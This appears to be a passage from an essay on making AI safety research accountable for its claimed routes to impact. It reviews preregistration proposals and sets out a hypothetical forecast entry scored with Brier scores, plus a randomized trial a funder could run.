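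Gundersen acknowledged that Registered Reports suit experiments that test a hypothesis, not the exploratory work that produces one. He also accepted that waiting for reviewers slows down researchers racing to publish a new idea, and that most AI conferences review papers only once, after a single deadline. He still concluded that journals should offer the format, and suggested that no one had yet submitted a Registered Report in AI and that it would be hard to find a venue for one.

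Ordinary preregistration needs only a dated document. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues designed a two-part form for studies that train a model to predict something. Before training, researchers record their question, their data, the outcome they will predict and how they will measure success. After training but before the final test, they record the finished model and any changes to the plan.

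Such choices can make results from the same data look very different. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of how far posts spread on social media. A model predicting whether a post would get at least 10 reposts could be right nearly 100% of the time, because so few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and never mention the second.

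Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several listed options instead of committing to one until the researchers reminded them to choose. When asked what they would do if the final test went badly, three described going back to the test data in ways that would make the result unreliable unless they reported doing so. Five of the six still saw benefits in the form. The study was too small to show that the form improves research, but it shows that people can fill in a plan without understanding that they have to stick to it.

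Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposed a template for experiments that treat AI agents much like human participants. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls someone's estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the instructions and other reasonable choices. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that AI models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

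In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model and prompts, and the history of any pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and whether the results shaped their hypothesis. Researchers can plan in stages if they say beforehand what they would do next for each possible result. They can also label work as exploratory.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until one works. Horton has a point about experiments, since sceptics can cheaply run their own versions. But nobody can rerun two years of a standards body's decisions, so a record made in advance matters more for a route to impact than for an experiment.

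### A registry for AI safety experiments

Aaron Scher sketched a registry for AI safety in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans in advance, and a linked journal would promise to publish the results even if negative. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also thought that automated researchers might read thousands of small studies, more than a person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

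Scher nevertheless concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given the effort it would take and its chances of success. Readers learn little from a failed experiment unless they trust that it was run competently, so experienced people would have to review the entries, which might be a poor use of their time. Researchers would have to write up negative results for a venue that their colleagues might not respect, and many would need to take part. Scher suggested simpler measures, such as offering small grants for writing up negative results or having prominent researchers argue for publishing them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders without a registry.

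Some of this work would be easier for a registry of routes to impact. Someone who checks whether a standards body has adopted a rule doesn't have to judge how well anyone ran an experiment, and a failed forecast takes one line to report. But the registry would need just as many people to take part.

### Stating cruxes in public

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposed that people record the reasons for their decisions and state their cruxes when a decision is complicated. Under this proposal, others would expect them to admit it if a crux turned out to be false, and they would say so publicly if their cruxes changed.

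Ngo thinks this works much better when individuals speak for themselves, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a group's statement. For example, he argues that if Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, the company's staff and the alignment community could have responded much more easily when it began advancing them.

Ngo also sets himself the standard that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. Readers can see whether he sticks to this standard or explains any change, but it would be hard to disprove because he gives no date and no test for depth or integrity. In 2020, Shlegeris made his five cruxes easier to check by giving each one a probability.

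Ngo would rather have individuals demand honest public conversations, and use what they hear to decide whom to work for and whom to fund, than have a central body judge people. This avoids giving one judge too much power. But it relies on somebody remembering what a researcher said years earlier, which is much more likely if the researcher is famous.

### A yearly record kept by outsiders

Arb Research already publishes a theory of change for most of the roughly 70 agendas in its yearly review of AI safety. The editions are dated and public, so anyone can compare them. The table compares the entries on sparse autoencoders in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and the next edition.

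| Field | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Break a model's activations into basic components in a principled way, then identify deception and other misbehaviour | The same |
| Target case | Pessimistic | Average |
| Alignment problems it could help with | Values are hard to specify; a superintelligence can fool its supervisors | The same two, and goals that generalise wrongly to new situations |

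DeepMind's negative results appeared between the two editions, but the theory of change stayed the same. What changed was the "target case", the reviewers' guess at how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant for. The 2025 edition also uses "average" for iterative alignment, which the 2024 edition called "optimistic-case". The reviewers therefore seem to have decided that sparse autoencoders would help mainly if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, though they also added a problem to the list. These fields don't show whether new evidence led to the changes or a different person filled them in.

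The same thing happens with indirect routes. Both editions justify capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, as a way to keep companies and regulators informed. Arb Research lists 34 papers under that heading for 2025, but a reader can't tell from a count of papers whether a regulator acted on them.

Outsiders have less reason than researchers to make an agenda look good, but they may misunderstand its rationale. The 2024 edition labelled the theory of change for iterative alignment "imputed", meaning that the reviewers had inferred it. The 2025 edition gives almost the same text without that label, so a reader could easily mistake it for something the companies had said. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025, although they also asked 50 specialists to look over their own areas. The entries contain no deadlines or probabilities, so nobody can score them.

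### A one-page entry

Researchers could keep a better record themselves by writing down what they expect to happen and naming someone to check whether it did. The table shows how Hanna might fill in a one-page form for a new, equally hypothetical project. This time she asked people who write testing standards what they needed. She plans to spend nine months finding out whether AI models that pass a safety test still pass when the questions come in a different format.

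| Field | Hanna's entry, 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Main route | Policy: standards bodies require safety tests in more than one format |
| Indicator | At least one of the five bodies she briefs publishes a draft with this requirement |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 15% |
| Comparison case | 5% without her project, according to a former standards official who has no part in it |
| Early check | By 31 March 2028, staff at three of the five bodies can describe her finding (50%) |
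| Second route | Direct: by the end of 2028, a developer reports using her test before releasing a model (30%) |
| Third route | Training: both her students work in AI safety at the end of 2028 (70%, or 60% without the project) |
| Scorer | A researcher at another university, who has confirmed that she can score every line |
| What failure would change | If the early check fails, Hanna stops briefing standards bodies and works with developers. If the main route fails, she won't use it to justify her next project |

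The comparison case stops Hanna from taking credit for things that would have happened anyway. If the official is right, her project raises the chance of a new requirement by 10 percentage points, not 15. Because she ranked the routes, she can still report her students' jobs as a benefit, but she can't later present them as the main purpose of the project.

The last line applies Ngo's idea about cruxes. If Hanna can't think of anything she would do differently after a failure, the standards bodies probably aren't the reason she chose the project.

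Hanna can amend the entry at any time by adding a dated line with her reason. She can't delete the old line, and the scorer still scores it. If a government sets up a new testing institute in September 2027 and Hanna decides it matters more than the five bodies, she can add a forecast about the institute. Readers can see when she made it and what she knew by then.

A researcher who can't foresee the use of her work marks the entry "exploratory, no route yet" and writes down her question and a date to review the entry. If she finds a route later, she adds it as an amendment, but until then she can't cite a specific benefit as her reason for doing the work. Hanna's arithmetic project would have been an exploratory entry.

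### Scoring the entry

Suppose that by the end of 2028 no standards body has published a draft, but a developer has used the test. The scorer gives each forecast a Brier score, the same squared error that Rastogi and colleagues used for the NeurIPS authors' predictions, so lower is better. For the main route, which failed, the score is

(0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
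|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body publishes a draft requirement | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Staff can describe the finding | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Developer uses the test | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Both students work in AI safety | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

Hanna's average Brier score is about 0.21. Her score on the main route is excellent even though the route failed, because the Brier score measures how well she predicted the outcome, not how much good she did. Readers need to look at both. She was right to expect little from the standards bodies, but she underestimated the developers.

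The failure is also little evidence about whether the route was worth trying. Hanna estimated that it had an 85% chance of failing, compared with 95% if she had never done the project. The early check is more informative because staff could hardly have described her finding if she had never briefed them.

Brier scores give researchers a reason to be honest about their chances. If the true probability is p and Hanna states q, her expected score is

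(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. If the true probability is 15%, she can expect about 0.13 by saying so and 0.33 by claiming 60%. She might get lucky on one forecast, since there is a 15% chance that the exaggerated claim will score better. Over ten independent forecasts like this one, that chance falls to 5%. Few researchers will make ten comparable forecasts within a few years, so a funder would learn about its applicants as a group long before it could judge any one of them.

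### Objections to the entry

Researchers may write entries so vague that no outcome would count as failure. The design mostly prevents this because the scorer must confirm, before the work begins, that she could tell success from failure. She would send back an entry that said only "raises awareness". Hofman's students needed reminders, which suggests that a form without a scorer would not be enough.

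Gaming is harder to prevent. A researcher could run the experiments first and register afterwards, so the form should include a question about pilot work, as Vaccaro's does. People can lie about this, but they would risk getting caught. A researcher could also choose an indicator that was likely to occur anyway, but the comparison case would reveal this if the outsider's estimate was accurate. A researcher who put 1% on every route would usually get excellent Brier scores, but would be telling the funder that the project was nearly hopeless.

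The entry can't reveal a rationalization that comes before the work starts. Suppose Hanna already favoured the new project out of curiosity before she thought of the standards bodies. She could still register that route on time, sincerely and with a sensible probability. The date on the entry shows that she thought of the benefit before she started work, but not that she thought of it before she came to favour the project. Her promise to change course after a failure helps a little, because it would be harder to keep if curiosity were her real motive.

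The form should take little time. If Hanna spends three hours on it, and the official and the scorer spend an hour each, the total is about a third of one per cent of nine months' full-time work. A funder with 100 grants a year would need 200 hours of outsiders' time. That is manageable, but it may be hard to find people who know the field and have no stake in the project. Scher expected the same difficulty with reviewers.

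Some entries could reveal dangerous information. Scher worried that a registry would either draw attention to dangerous research or omit it and leave gaps that a novice could notice and fill. But Scher suspected that the worry about gaps was too broad, since it would count against any clear map of the field. Registering an experiment also shouldn't oblige researchers to publish a dangerous result, though withholding it could reveal something too.

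A route to impact usually reveals less than an experimental plan, and Hofman and colleagues point out that existing services let authors keep a dated plan private until they choose to release it. Private entries could even reward caution. Kulveit's group in Prague got almost no credit for withholding its ideas about language models, but with a sealed, dated entry it could have shown later that it had them. The design therefore answers most of this objection for sensitive work, as long as the funder can keep the entries confidential.

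A written plan can also make people reluctant to change course. One of Hofman's students had registered a plan to fill gaps in the survey data with the average answer. The student later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan because of the form, even though the form had a space for reporting changes. Allowing amendments therefore only partly solves the problem. Funders would also have to make clear that they won't penalise a researcher who changes her route and gives an honest reason.

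The design does little about private work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, mostly in teams at AI companies, and a funder can't make them register anything. A company could volunteer to keep sealed entries and let an outside scorer read them. Individual staff could follow Ngo's proposal and state their own cruxes, if their employers allowed it.

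The other large gap is that the scoring misses benefits that arrive late. If one of Hanna's students prevents a disaster in 2042, the scorer will have finished long before. Early checks help only if the early steps predict the later ones, and sometimes they don't. Some heart drugs, for example, suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients. Someone can still add a late benefit to the record, with the date they noticed it. It would count in the project's favour, but not as something Hanna foresaw.

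### A trial that a funder could run

Vaccaro wants funders to consider requiring preregistration for experiments with AI agents. Before requiring anything similar for routes to impact, a funder could test the idea on its own grants. Every successful applicant would write an entry describing their intended route to impact before starting work. The funder would then tell a random half of them that a scorer would check their entry and publish it beside their final report. It would keep the other half's entries sealed until the end.

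When the grants ended, raters who didn't know which group was which would compare each final report with its entry. They would count silent switches, meaning reports that led with a benefit the entry had ranked lower or left out and didn't acknowledge the change. If half the sealed group and 30% of the scored group switched silently, the funder would need about 93 grants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most alignment funders would have to pool their grants or wait several years to reach that number.

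If both groups switched silently about equally often, the funder should drop the requirement. If silent switches fell and open amendments rose by the same amount, the entry would be working as intended, because researchers would still be changing their minds but readers would know. The funder should also check what the scored group applied to do next. If those researchers started avoiding exploratory work, or chose projects mainly because the indicators were quick to measure, the requirement could do more harm than the silent switches.

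This trial would test the effect of scoring and publishing the entries, but not of writing them, since both groups write them. To test the effect of writing, the funder could ask a random half of a new set of applicants to fill in the form for their two best ideas before choosing between them, and see whether more of that half abandoned the idea they had first preferred. Finding out whether they chose better would take much longer. If the main route succeeded for 15% of projects without the form and 25% with it, the funder would need about 250 funded projects in each group to detect the difference.
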